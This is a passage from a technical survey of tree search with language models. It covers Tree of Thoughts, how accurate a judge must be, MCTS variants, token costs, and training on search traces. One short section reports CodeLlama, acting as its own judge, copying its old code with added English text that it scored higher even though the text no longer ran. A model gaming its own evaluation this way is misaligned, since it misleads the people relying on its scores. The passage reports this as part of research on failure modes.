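| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct colourings and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was correct. Its criticisms referred to links that did not exist. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but it would have done better by rejecting every colouring, since 76.4% of them were wrong.

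The error rates for the Game of 24 look much less harmful, but their effect depends on how many answers are correct to begin with. If a share $p$ of answers is correct, and the judge rejects a share $r$ of the correct ones and accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

With $p$ at 5%, as in the Game of 24, only 29% of accepted answers would be correct. On Blocksworld, where $p$ was 40%, the figure would be 75%, even though GPT-4 accepted wrong answers more often there. This may be why self-criticism helped on Blocksworld but not on the Game of 24. The actual result on the Game of 24 was far below 29%, probably because GPT-4 never found a correct answer for many games, so any answer it accepted for those was wrong. When it rejected a correct answer, its mistaken criticism also went into the prompt for the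 next attempt.

### Ranking is easier than accepting

With GPT-4 as the judge, Yao and colleagues solved 74% of the same 100 games. The two results are compatible because the judge in Tree of Thoughts has an easier task during the search. It only has to rank the candidates well enough to put a good one in the top five, and doesn't have to determine whether any state is good enough to stop at.

Suppose that exactly one of $N$ candidates is good, that the judge rates it above any given bad candidate with probability $q$, and that these comparisons are independent. If the program keeps $b$ states, the good one survives with probability

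$$\sum_{i=0}^{b-1}\binom{N-1}{i}(1-q)^i q^{N-1-i}$$

| Comparisons the judge gets right | 8 candidates, keep 1 | 8 candidates, keep 5 | 40 candidates, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21% | 99.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 48% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 95% | 70% | over 99.9% | 96% |

In the first round of the Game of 24, with about eight candidates, even a mediocre judge almost never drops the good state. The second round has about 40 candidates, but several of them usually lead to 24, so the last column understates how well a judge would do in this game. The column is more realistic for a problem with many possible steps and few good ones, where a judge that is right 80% of the time is nearly useless and one that is right 95% of the time works very well.

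*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) notes that some accounts of the method treat evaluating a state and testing whether it is a solution as one function, while classical search programs keep them separate.

A search can solve more problems when a rule-based check, rather than a model judge, chooses the final answer. Lin and colleagues ran a beam search modelled on Tree of Thoughts with three models from 2024. It solved 54% of Games of 24 on average when the program returned the answer that the model judge rated highest, and 79% when a simple rule-based check made the final choice. On mini crosswords, where the program also received a short list of candidate words for every clue, the same change raised the score from 45% to 90%. On Blocksworld, the search solved nothing either way.

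The 25-point gap on the Game of 24 is surprising, since the final check is a line of arithmetic. Leaving the final choice to GPT-4 might have lowered Tree of Thoughts' score more than such simple arithmetic suggests. GPT-4 rejected a fifth of correct expressions in the self-critique experiments, and the judges here may have made similar mistakes.

### A threshold near 90%

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a judge must be before tree search is worth using. They had a small model, CodeLlama-13B, write database queries for the question collections Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They compared three ways of using a judge.

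- Best-of-n (they call it re-ranking) chose among five complete programs.
- Refinement had the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search extended the highest-scoring partial program by one clause or one line. The model then completed the program from there, and the best score among the completions became the score of the new step.

The experiment used a simulated judge so that its accuracy could be controlled. The judge looked up a program's true score in the answer key, then returned that score with a set probability and otherwise returned 1 minus the score.

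When the simulated judge was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than both other methods. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them. On the database questions, all three methods needed a judge that was about 80% accurate to do better than the model's single most probable answer.

Best-of-n is less sensitive to the judge's errors because it uses the judge only once, on finished programs. Tree search uses it at every step, and a high score for a bad step leads the search further down the wrong branch. Chen and colleagues found that the search then hardly explored the alternatives. Wrong pruning is so damaging in long searches because errors compound in the same way.

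Even with a perfect judge, tree search gained only a few points over best-of-n on the database questions, scoring 76.2% against 71.0% on Spider and 29.3% against 27.0% on Bird. Refinement scored 32.7% on Bird, although its lead over the tree could be chance. In about half of the cases where refinement succeeded and the tree failed, the tree had picked a wrong step from several with equal scores. None of the completions of those steps had been correct, so the steps could all have a score of 0. A judge that is always right about finished answers therefore gives no guidance on which step to choose until at least one completion is correct.

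The 90% mark comes from one small model on short programs, so it is not a general rule. It depends on how often the proposer gets a whole answer right. CodeLlama answered 62.3% of the Spider questions correctly without any judge, so five samples usually included a correct answer. In the Game of 24, GPT-4's chains of thought were rarely correct, so best-of-n had far fewer correct answers to choose from, and the tree search beat it even with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

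### Which judges reach 90%

Chen and colleagues also tested real models as judges. They showed each model a correct and an incorrect program separately and counted how often the correct one scored higher, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | GSM8K | Spider | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 62.2% | 58.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.1% | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.8% | 76.5% | 76.2% |
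| GPT-3.5 Turbo, after running the program | 76.5% | 90.0% | 89.2% |

In 2024 the best judge was more than 90% accurate on school mathematics but fell well short of that on database queries. Running the queries helped more than using a better model did. In half of a sample of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird, it chose a query that did not run, an error that takes very little computation to catch.

Reaching 90% in this test was not enough for tree search to beat best-of-n. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, using the results of running the queries, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider questions and best-of-n solved 67.0%. No real judge gave tree search a statistically significant lead. One reason may be that a search keeps producing new candidates, which can be harder to tell apart than those in a fixed test. Tree search was also slower, taking 266 seconds per Bird question with the best judge for Spider,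 a fine-tuned CodeLlama, compared with 16 for best-of-n. Chen and colleagues could have saved time by judging partial programs directly, but models struggled to do this in a preliminary study.

No tree search was run with GPT-4 Turbo, the one judge that clearly passed 90%, because it was too expensive for the full experiments. No reasoning models were tested either. Current models would very likely score above 90% on GSM8K and probably do much better on the queries. But they also solve most school mathematics problems in one attempt, so a search would add little there. Its usefulness depends on whether they can judge answers to problems at the limit of their ability, where a wrong answer from a strong model may be harder to spot than one from CodeLlama.

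Even judges trained to evaluate prose fell well short of 90% accuracy, and reaching 90% may not be possible because people often disagree about prose.

### Training a judge of steps

Training is another way to get a better judge. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on whether the final answer was correct, which makes it an outcome reward model. A process reward model learns to score each step, so a search can use it on partial solutions.

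The training data needs a label for every step. People can read solutions and mark each step as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. A program can also produce labels by having a model complete the solution $K$ times from the state after the step. If $k$ of the completions reach the known answer, the label is

$$\hat{v} = \frac{k}{K}$$

In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use Monte Carlo tree search to generate such labels without human work. This method spends more trials on branches that have done well.

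The two kinds of label measure different things. In the puzzle of making 13 from 2, 3 and 7, a person checking for errors would accept the step 2 + 3 = 5, but a label based on completions would be 0 because the step leads to a dead end. Tree search needs this second kind of information. In tests of step-level judges, the judge usually reads a worked solution and has to find the first wrong step, if there is one. A judge could do well on such a test and still overlook dead ends.

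Labels from completions are sometimes wrong because they depend on the model that writes the completions. Suppose a state can lead to the right answer, but the model gets there from it only 5% of the time. If the model writes eight completions, all of them will fail about 66% of the time, and the state will be labeled hopeless. An accurate judge would help a search most at difficult states like this one. A model also sometimes reaches the right answer after a wrong step, which gives that step a good label.

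### How search exploits a judge's mistakes

A more thorough search can make a judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose a judge gives its top score to one in 200 wrong answers. With five wrong candidates, the chance that at least one gets the top score is about 2.5%, but with 400 it is 87%. This is probably why Cobbe and colleagues' results got worse beyond about 400 samples per problem.

Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama refine its own mathematics programs and judge the results. The model often ignored the instruction to fix a program and instead copied the old one, adding explanations in English that shared words with the problem. As judge, it gave these texts higher scores, although they no longer ran as programs. Accuracy fell from 39.4% for the model's first answer to 10.2%. It recovered to 42.2% once the researchers scored anything that didn't run as 0 and showed the judge the results of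 the programs that did.

Another proposed remedy is to trust a judge less when its scores vary. Mo and Xin (2023), in *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models*, collected 20 samples for each state and divided its score by the variance. With Llama 2, this raised the success rate on the Game of 24 from 56% to 65%, a difference that could be luck with only 100 games. The method may help when a judge's scores vary, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, because consistent scores have a low variance and dividing by a low variance raises the score.

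### Having the model write the checker

For puzzles with clear rules, a program can avoid most of these problems if the language model writes code beforehand and takes no part in the search. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, had GPT-4 write two short Python functions for each type of puzzle. The successor function lists every state one step away, and the goal test decides whether a state is a solution. A person who understood the puzzle checked the code and pointed out errors. An ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search then used the two functions.

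For the Game of 24, GPT-4 needed 2.2 exchanges on average to produce both functions. The resulting programs went through all 1,362 games in two to seven seconds, about as long as GPT-4 took to reply once. Katz and colleagues estimate that Tree of Thoughts would need about 102,000 calls to the model for the same games. On 502 Blocksworld problems, the search generated at least 129,000 states and solved every problem in under ten seconds. Calling GPT-4 for each state would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000.

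They report that the programs solved 1,361 games and correctly found that the remaining one has no solution. That last finding may be wrong. The goal test they print as an example requires the result to equal 24 exactly, but Python's ordinary arithmetic rounds fractions and gives 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) as 23.99999999999999. This is the only solution to 3, 3, 8 and 8, so the printed code would find no solution to that game. The remaining game may be a different one, but someone still has to verify a language model's code before it can serve as a checker.

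In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) replaced the human reviewer with automatic tests. For the Game of 24, one test checks that the goal test rejects a state containing both 24 and 1, because the 1 is still unused. Another compares the successor function's output with a known list of next states. When a test fails, the program sends the model the failing example and prompts it for a correction.

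In the Game of 24, the tests caught code from two models that removed every copy of a number after using it once, so a second 4 vanished. In Blocksworld, they caught code from several models that let the robot arm pick up a block while already holding another, which then disappeared. With GPT-4o, the first version of the code solved between 40% and 100% of the problems on average, depending on the puzzle. After all the tests, the code solved 93% of the problems in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze, and 100% in the other four puzzles.

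Code that passes the tests can still be wrong. In one version of the Sokoban experiment, code from Llama 3.1 70B passed every test but solved nothing, because it let the player push one box into another. Adding a test that no two objects share a square raised the result from 0% to 82%. Cao and colleagues therefore validated every solution separately.

This approach works only where someone can state the rules in code. In their crossword experiment, Katz and colleagues gave the program ten possible words for every clue, always including the right one. That removed the need to generate words and judge whether they fit the clue, which is the part of the task that requires a language model.

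Even with exact rules, a program can't try every state in a large search, so it needs an estimate of which states are promising. The model can write this estimate as code too. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), models wrote functions that score states in planning problems, and the researchers kept the best of ten for each type of problem. Searches with these functions solved more complex problems than programs that chose each move directly, although the direct programs were faster on simple ones.

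A scoring function of this kind can still be wrong, but the program doesn't have to discard states based on its scores. Lin and colleagues built a search that tries the model's suggestions first, in order of their scores, and then all the remaining legal steps if those fail. A bad score can therefore delay the solution but can't rule it out. An exact check determines when the search stops. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the search solved every Game of 24 and Blocksworld problem in their tests while visiting far fewer states than brute force did.

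## Choosing which branch to extend, and what it costs

Both searches in Tree of Thoughts treat a score as final. In the Game of 24, the search permanently discards any state outside the top five, and in the crosswords, it abandons a grid after a single judgment of "impossible". Monte Carlo tree search instead treats scores as estimates and revises them as it explores each branch further. This takes more computation, and a program could use that computation for something simpler, such as generating additional complete chains of thought.

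### Monte Carlo tree search

For every state in its tree, the program records how many trials have passed through that state and their rewards. It repeats four steps until its budget runs out.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the original problem, the program moves down the tree one branch at a time until it reaches a state that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The proposer suggests several next steps from that state, and the program adds the resulting states to the tree.
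3. **Simulation.** The program continues quickly from a new state to an end point, to get a rough idea of where the branch leads.
4. **Back-propagation.** It uses the rewards on this path to update the record of every state along it.

At each fork, the selection step takes the branch $a$ of state $s$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the branch's estimated reward, usually the average so far. $N(s)$ is the number of trials that have reached the fork, and $N(s,a)$ is the number that then took the branch. The second term is a bonus for branches with few trials, scaled by the weight $w$.

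Suppose ten trials have reached a fork with two branches, and $w$ is 0.5.

| Branch | Trials | Average reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average. If that trial scores 0, B's average drops to 0.27 and its total to 0.71, so the program returns to A. If the trial scores 1, B's average rises to 0.60 and its total to 1.05, so the program stays with B. Without the bonus, it would have kept choosing A as long as A's average stayed above 0.40.

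A branch's bonus grows slowly while the program tries other branches, so an unlucky early score delays a good branch but doesn't eliminate it. If the budget runs out before the program returns to that branch, though, the effect is the same as pruning it.

### A model that predicts the next state

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied this search to language models in the same month that Tree of Thoughts appeared. Its method, RAP, uses one prompt to have the model propose an action and another to have the same model predict the resulting state. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 did both in a single line when it wrote an equation followed by the remaining numbers.

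In Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, a state describes where every block is. Ordinary code lists the legal moves, and the model predicts what each move changes. Each move gets one reward based on the probability the model assigns to it and another based on how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets. Hao and colleagues note that the model's probabilities are informative near the goal but less reliable far from it, so they may be a poor guide on long tasks.

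In school math problems, each action is a smaller question, and the model predicts the next state by answering it several times. The reward is the share of those answers that match the most common one. This reward takes a lot of compute, so during simulation the program picks each step using a reward that takes less. After all the trials, returning the path from the trial with the highest reward usually works best.

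With LLaMA-33B, a 2023 model from Meta, RAP solved 64% of Blocksworld problems that needed two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought prompting solved almost none. In one planning setting, the same small model with RAP scored a third higher than GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting. RAP also beat chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency on the mathematics problems.

The Blocksworld result doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because code also supplied the legal moves and compared each state with the goal. A chain of thought doesn't normally get that help. RAP also depends on the model's predictions, so if the model misplaces a block, the program works out both the legal moves and the reward from the wrong position.

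### What a tree costs

Yao and colleagues reported what their search cost on the Game of 24. The last column divides the cost by the success rate.

| Method | Generated tokens per game | Cost per game | Games solved | Cost per solved game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct answers | 1,800 | $0.13 | 33% | $0.39 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 6,700 | $0.47 | 49% | $0.96 |
| Tree | 5,500 | $0.74 | 74% | $1.00 |

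The tree's advantage over sampling chains was that it solved games on which a hundred chains had all failed, though its solutions were no cheaper.

The tree generated fewer tokens than the chains but cost more, almost certainly because of its prompts, which providers also charge for. The program sends the worked examples again with every call, while many samples of a chain can share one prompt. Yao and colleagues' figure of 1,400 prompt tokens per game for the tree looks like a slip. At GPT-4's prices at the time, 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand generated ones, that figure would put the tree's cost at $0.37, not $0.74. A cost of $0.74 implies about 13,700 prompt tokens and a total of 19,200, which matches the figure that *Caterpillar of Thoughts* gives for the tree with prompts included.

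In *Fleet of Agents*, Potamitis, Klein and colleagues (2024) measured almost the same cost, $75.02 for all 100 games. Their own method keeps a fixed number of partial solutions and extends each one independently for a few steps. It then randomly picks which ones to continue, favouring those with high scores, so promising ones get several copies and poor ones tend to disappear. With GPT-4 and the same prompts, it solved 76 games for $62.93.

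On the mini crosswords, Potamitis and colleagues got 46.0% of letters right for $12.94 with their own method and 39.7% for $48.99 with Tree of Thoughts. Yao and colleagues had reported 78% for Tree of Thoughts, so the set-ups must have differed, and the saving may not hold for the original version.

Yao and colleagues generally expect a tree to need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a single chain, and they recommend it only for tasks where a chain struggles. Their results on easier tasks support this advice. The tree added only four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and one point on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. They attribute the StrategyQA result to missing knowledge, which more branches can't supply.

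### Spending the same budget on chains

A higher score doesn't show that a method is better designed if it also used many times more computation. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared methods at equal numbers of queries and tokens, with up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question in the main experiments. Across five sets of questions, self-consistency usually matched or beat more elaborate methods. In one of those methods, copies of a model debate by reading each other's answers, but the answers became more alike with each round, so later rounds added little.

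On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts beat the other methods by a wide margin with GPT-4, even at equal budgets, because the others soon stopped improving. With GPT-3.5, it fell well behind self-consistency. Yao and colleagues had found Tree of Thoughts ahead with GPT-3.5, by 19% to 3%, but they compared it with a single chain of thought, which uses far less compute.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of why voting stops improving. If a question has only two possible answers, adding chains makes the vote increasingly certain to pick the answer that each chain gives more than half the time, even if that answer is wrong. On hard games, GPT-4's chains were rarely right, so extra votes could do little and a tree could help more.

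Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, compared best-of-n with beam search, which Yao and colleagues used on the Game of 24. They used budgets of 4 to 256 generations and found that the best method here also depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. On harder questions, the model is less likely to sample a correct answer, so guidance during the search can help more. By choosing the method according to difficulty, Snell and colleagues could nearly match best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. At small budgets, this worked even when they predicted the difficulty instead of using known answers to measure it.

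Newer models seem to gain less from wide beams. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B became much less accurate once the beam kept more than two states. Models without reasoning training also got worse, though less steeply. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, wider beams either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Every extra state also uses more tokens.

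### Slow starts and empty trees

Some searches use a budget badly even when it is large enough. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran two recent tree methods with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*. They used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Besides accuracy, they recorded how often a search produced a complete answer, right or wrong. These are the shares for MATH-500.

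| Method and model | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPTS, 3B | 29.4% | 52.2% | 66.2% | 71.2% |
| DPTS, 8B | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| SSDP, 3B | 68.8% | 79.4% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| SSDP, 8B | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

DPTS is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Its estimates are unreliable until it has run enough trials through each part of the tree, so at first it chooses branches almost at random. It uses its tokens to start many solutions, and with the 8B model and the smallest budget, it ran out of tokens before finishing a single answer on 74% of the problems. Problems that take more steps need more trials before the estimates settle. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, the same model finished at least one answer on 67.4% of problems with 3,000 tokens and on 99.2% with 10,000.

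SSDP saves tokens by merging branches that seem to make the same point. It converts each new step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and compares it with those of sibling steps. If the similarity of two steps is above 0.75, SSDP keeps one and permanently discards the unexplored continuations of the other. This produces answers quickly, but a search that merges too many branches soon has none left to extend. On average, SSDP used about 2,000 tokens whether it was allowed 3,000 or 10,000.

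The worst case was GSM8K with the 3B model, where the search ran out of branches on 1,308 of the 1,319 problems and accuracy was about 24%. Mahila and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's embeddings lie closer together, so the fixed threshold of 0.75 merges steps that are different. SSDP can therefore discard good states, as a judge can, but it does so because they resemble other states rather than because they look bad.

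The study has no simple baseline, but figures from *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggest that one would have done well. In that paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B used about 12,700 tokens to write sixteen complete answers to a MATH-500 problem, or roughly 800 each, so a budget of 3,000 tokens would cover three. A single answer was right 46% of the time, while SSDP reached 47.8% with the 8B model and a 3,000-token budget. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different versions of the model or different prompts.

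### Giving every candidate a fair trial

Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with a larger budget. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) found this with a search modelled on AlphaZero, the superhuman Go and chess program. When the search gave wrong answers, it had put most of its trials into a few options it had favoured early on. It then chose its next step mainly by number of trials, so a larger budget made the imbalance worse.

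Sequential halving replaced the rule for choosing the next step. With eight candidates and 24 trials, the program runs three rounds of eight trials. Each candidate gets one trial in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third. A branch that looks good early can't take all the trials, because the survivors of each round get equal shares.

The program chooses candidates for the first round by adding a random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and keeping the candidates with the highest totals. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to sampling candidates by probability without picking any twice.

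Ugadiarov and colleagues tested both rules with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that they fine-tuned for each task, together with a trained judge.

| Task and rule | Small budget | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero rule | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, halving | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero rule | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24, halving | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

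The new rule fixes the decline at large budgets but doesn't help at small ones. Most of the gain came from the halving. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 points.

Best-of-32 with the same judge scored 53.4% on GSM8K and 54.1% on the Game of 24. The search with halving scored 5 points higher on GSM8K, using about five times as many tokens, and 31 points higher on the Game of 24, using about twice as many.

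### Limiting the width of each layer

A search can also waste computation by using too much of it near the top of the tree. If every state has two branches, a tree 16 steps deep has 65,536 states in its last layer alone, and a search that keeps adding early alternatives may never get far down. Xu and colleagues limit the number of states at each depth. Once a layer is full, the program extends only states in that layer or below it. With at most eight states per layer, 16 layers and 16 finished answers, the basic version generates no more than 8 × 16 + 16 = 144 states.

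The program can still backtrack, but not above the deepest full layer. If all eight states in that layer contain the same early mistake, the basic version can't undo it. An optional rule makes this less likely. When the program finishes an answer, it deletes all the unfinished states that began with the same first step as that answer, which makes room for states with other first steps. Another optional rule stops the search when two finished answers agree.

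Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-14B at similar token counts and averaged the results over two sets of competition mathematics, a programming test and a set of logic puzzles. One baseline uses adaptive branching, in which the program decides during the search whether to widen or deepen the tree.

| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive branching | 36.9% | 25,500 |
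| Monte Carlo tree search | 38.7% | 32,900 |
| Best-of-10 | 39.4% | 22,100 |
| Beam search | 41.3% | 20,800 |
| Width limit alone | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| Width limit with both optional rules | 45.7% | 29,700 |

The width limit alone beat beam search by only 0.4 points. Deleting similar beginnings seems to have mattered more. It raised accuracy to 44.9% but doubled the number of tokens, which stopping early then reduced.

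Adaptive branching mainly saved tokens. With larger budgets, it scored 40.5% using 54,000 tokens, while ordinary Monte Carlo tree search scored 41.2% using 115,000. Adaptive branching was a baseline here, in a paper about a competing method, so its developers might have got better results from it.

These token counts also leave out a large part of the cost. They cover what the model wrote as proposer, but Qwen3 was also the judge, and it reasoned at length before each verdict. Best-of-n needs one verdict per answer, while a tree needs one per step, and an answer could have up to 16 steps on the mathematics and logic problems and up to 64 on the programming test. Wei and colleagues propose in their survey that researchers report all these costs together, with the approximation

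$$C \approx 2P_{\text{prop}}T_{\text{prop}} + 2P_{\text{judge}}T_{\text{judge}} + C_{\text{check}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in each model, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of running any checker. By this measure, the width-limited search would probably lose some of its advantage over best-of-n.

They also recommend reporting how long a search takes, because a program can sample complete answers in parallel but has to wait for each evaluation during a tree search. Chen and colleagues had already found tree search much slower than best-of-n. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, Xu and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per problem for best-of-16, 2.7 for beam search, 8.3 for the width-limited search and 15.6 for Monte Carlo tree search. The width-limited search was the most accurate, at 62.4% against 54.3% for best-of-16, so whether to use it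 depends partly on how long the user can wait.

### Spending less where the candidates agree

Many branches differ little from one another. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a beam search with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and compared continuations of the same state. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, and more similar continuations led to fewer different answers.

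Their program measures how much the candidates for a step differ before it pays for their continuations. With $B$ candidates and embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_B$, the measure is the average difference over all pairs,

$$\hat{U} = \frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

If $\hat{U}$ is low compared with other states, the program keeps only the two candidates with the best scores and gives each of them two continuations instead of four. Otherwise it doesn't reduce the search. Like SSDP, this rule relies on similarity, but it always leaves two candidates, so it can't empty the tree by itself. Because the threshold is relative, it should depend less on how close together a particular model's embeddings are.

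The rule mostly saves tokens and leaves accuracy about the same. With GPT-4o and beam search, it cut tokens by 25% on GSM8K, 40% on MATH-500 and 48% on a set of competition problems, while accuracy changed by at most one point. With Llama-3.1-8B and beam search, it cut tokens by 17% on GSM8K.

The largest reduction in tokens that Huang and colleagues report is 90%, for Monte Carlo tree search with Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. Token use fell from 134,000 to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. But ordinary beam search reached 86.7% on the same problems with 10,000 tokens. Much of the reduction was therefore in tokens that a simpler search would not have used.

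### The best search with a perfect estimate

None of these rules comes with a proof that it is the best way to use a budget. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* proves which search is best in a simplified setting, where the program knows, for every state $x$, the expected number $O(x)$ of further steps that the best possible search would need from there. The best search keeps one state at a time. It generates continuations of that state until one has a lower $O$, moves to it, and never returns to an earlier state. The resulting tree is a single path with rejected states hanging from it, like the legs of a caterpillar.

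The argument depends on the fact that moving to a better state loses nothing. A rejected state was worse than the current one when the program left it, and its $O$ doesn't change, so it can't become the best option later. Compared with sampling independent chains, the computation saved can grow exponentially with the length of the problem.

So a program needs a wide beam or long jumps back up the tree only because its estimates are wrong. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* proves that random, independent errors do limited harm, since the program can rate a state several times and average the results. But if the errors follow the worst possible pattern, the number of steps can grow exponentially even when every estimate is within a fixed percentage of the truth. A language model's errors probably fall between these cases, since some are random and others, such as GPT-4's rejection of "agend", are not.

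The program that solved 81% of the Games of 24 with GPT-4 is a more cautious version of the one in the proof. It stores every state it has seen and picks the next one to extend at random, with odds that strongly favor highly rated states, so it can recover from a bad choice. It used 15,300 tokens per game including prompts, about 20% fewer than the tree's 19,200.

With only 100 games, the seven-point lead over Tree of Thoughts could be luck. A game also counted as solved if either of two runs found a solution. Part of the saving comes from this program stopping as soon as it finds a solution, while the original tree search always runs all its rounds. Yao and colleagues had themselves suggested stopping early to make their search more efficient.

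## Trial and error inside a single chain of reasoning

Tree of Thoughts makes about a hundred separate calls to the model for each Game of 24 puzzle. A model can also search within a single reply, where it lists options, reaches a dead end and returns to an earlier option. This search needs no program to store states, but the model has to keep track of what it has tried.

### Showing the model a search

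A model will write such a text if its prompt contains examples. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024), first released a few months after Tree of Thoughts in 2023, replaced the clean solutions in GPT-4's prompt with records of a search. The example for the numbers 8, 6, 4 and 4 begins with 4 − 4 = 0, which doesn't lead to 24. Later it tries 8 − 6 = 2, which leaves 4, 4 and 2. Adding the two fours leaves 8 and 2, which can give 10, 6, 16 or 4 but not 24, so it moves on. After a few more tries it reaches 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

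They used the same 100 hard games as Yao and colleagues.

| Method | Games solved | Calls per game | Prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4% | 1 | 421 | 46 |
| Tree | 69% | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| Search in one reply | 71% | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |

The two-point lead over the tree could easily be luck, but the single reply used only a third of the tokens. Some of its failures had little to do with searching. In three games GPT-4 found a solution and kept going without presenting it, and in four it had the right steps but made a mistake in the final expression. In nine others it ran out of tokens.

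GPT-4 departed from the procedure in the examples by visiting fewer states than a comparable ordinary depth-first search, presumably because it tried promising steps earlier. But it still searched longer when the examples were longer, and gave up sooner when they contained only one or two attempts.

On the mini crosswords, the method got 52% of words right with two calls per puzzle. Sel and colleagues compare this with 46.5% for the tree search, but Yao and colleagues reported 60% for the tree search, so it's doubtful that the method did better. About a quarter of the method's errors came from misreading the letter pattern on the board, which the tree search reads with ordinary code.

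Training on such records helped a weaker model far more than prompting did. GPT-3.5 solved 3% of games with either kind of prompt. After fine-tuning on 900 examples, it solved 12% with chains of thought and 63% with written-out searches.

### Training on mistakes

Most of the text used to train language models shows the result of someone's work and leaves out the false starts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training text includes them. They wrote twelve simple search programs for Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with a variable target, and had them play 500,000 four-number games. Every state a program visited became a line of text. The programs reached the target in only 57% of the games.

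In one game the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. The clean solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. The search record starts with 74 − 44 = 30 and shows that 36 − 24 = 12 would leave 30 and 12. Dozens of lines then cover four other first steps before the search returns to that state and finds 30 − 12 = 18.

Gandhi and colleagues trained one small model from scratch on the search records, including the failures, and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 games. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.3% of games and the second solved 25.7%. The first model also did its own arithmetic and made about two errors per search, whereas the programs it learned from computed every result exactly.

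Further training on correctness raised the model's score by another five or six points. The improved versions solved about 36% of a sample of training games on which the original programs had failed, and about 4% of a harder sample that none of the twelve programs could solve, so the model had learned to do more than imitate them.

Search records can be too long for the model, which could read and write at most 4,096 tokens, while a record for a game with five numbers can run to 60,000. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that the programs that generated the records used rules of thumb to keep them short, and solved fewer games as a result.

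### One long search or many short attempts

The searching model could write thousands of tokens on a game that the other model answered in a few lines, so part of its advantage may have come from extra computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal computation. One model wrote a single search of up to 4,096 tokens. The other, trained only on correct solutions, sampled many short answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was right, which amounts to best-of-n with a perfect checker.

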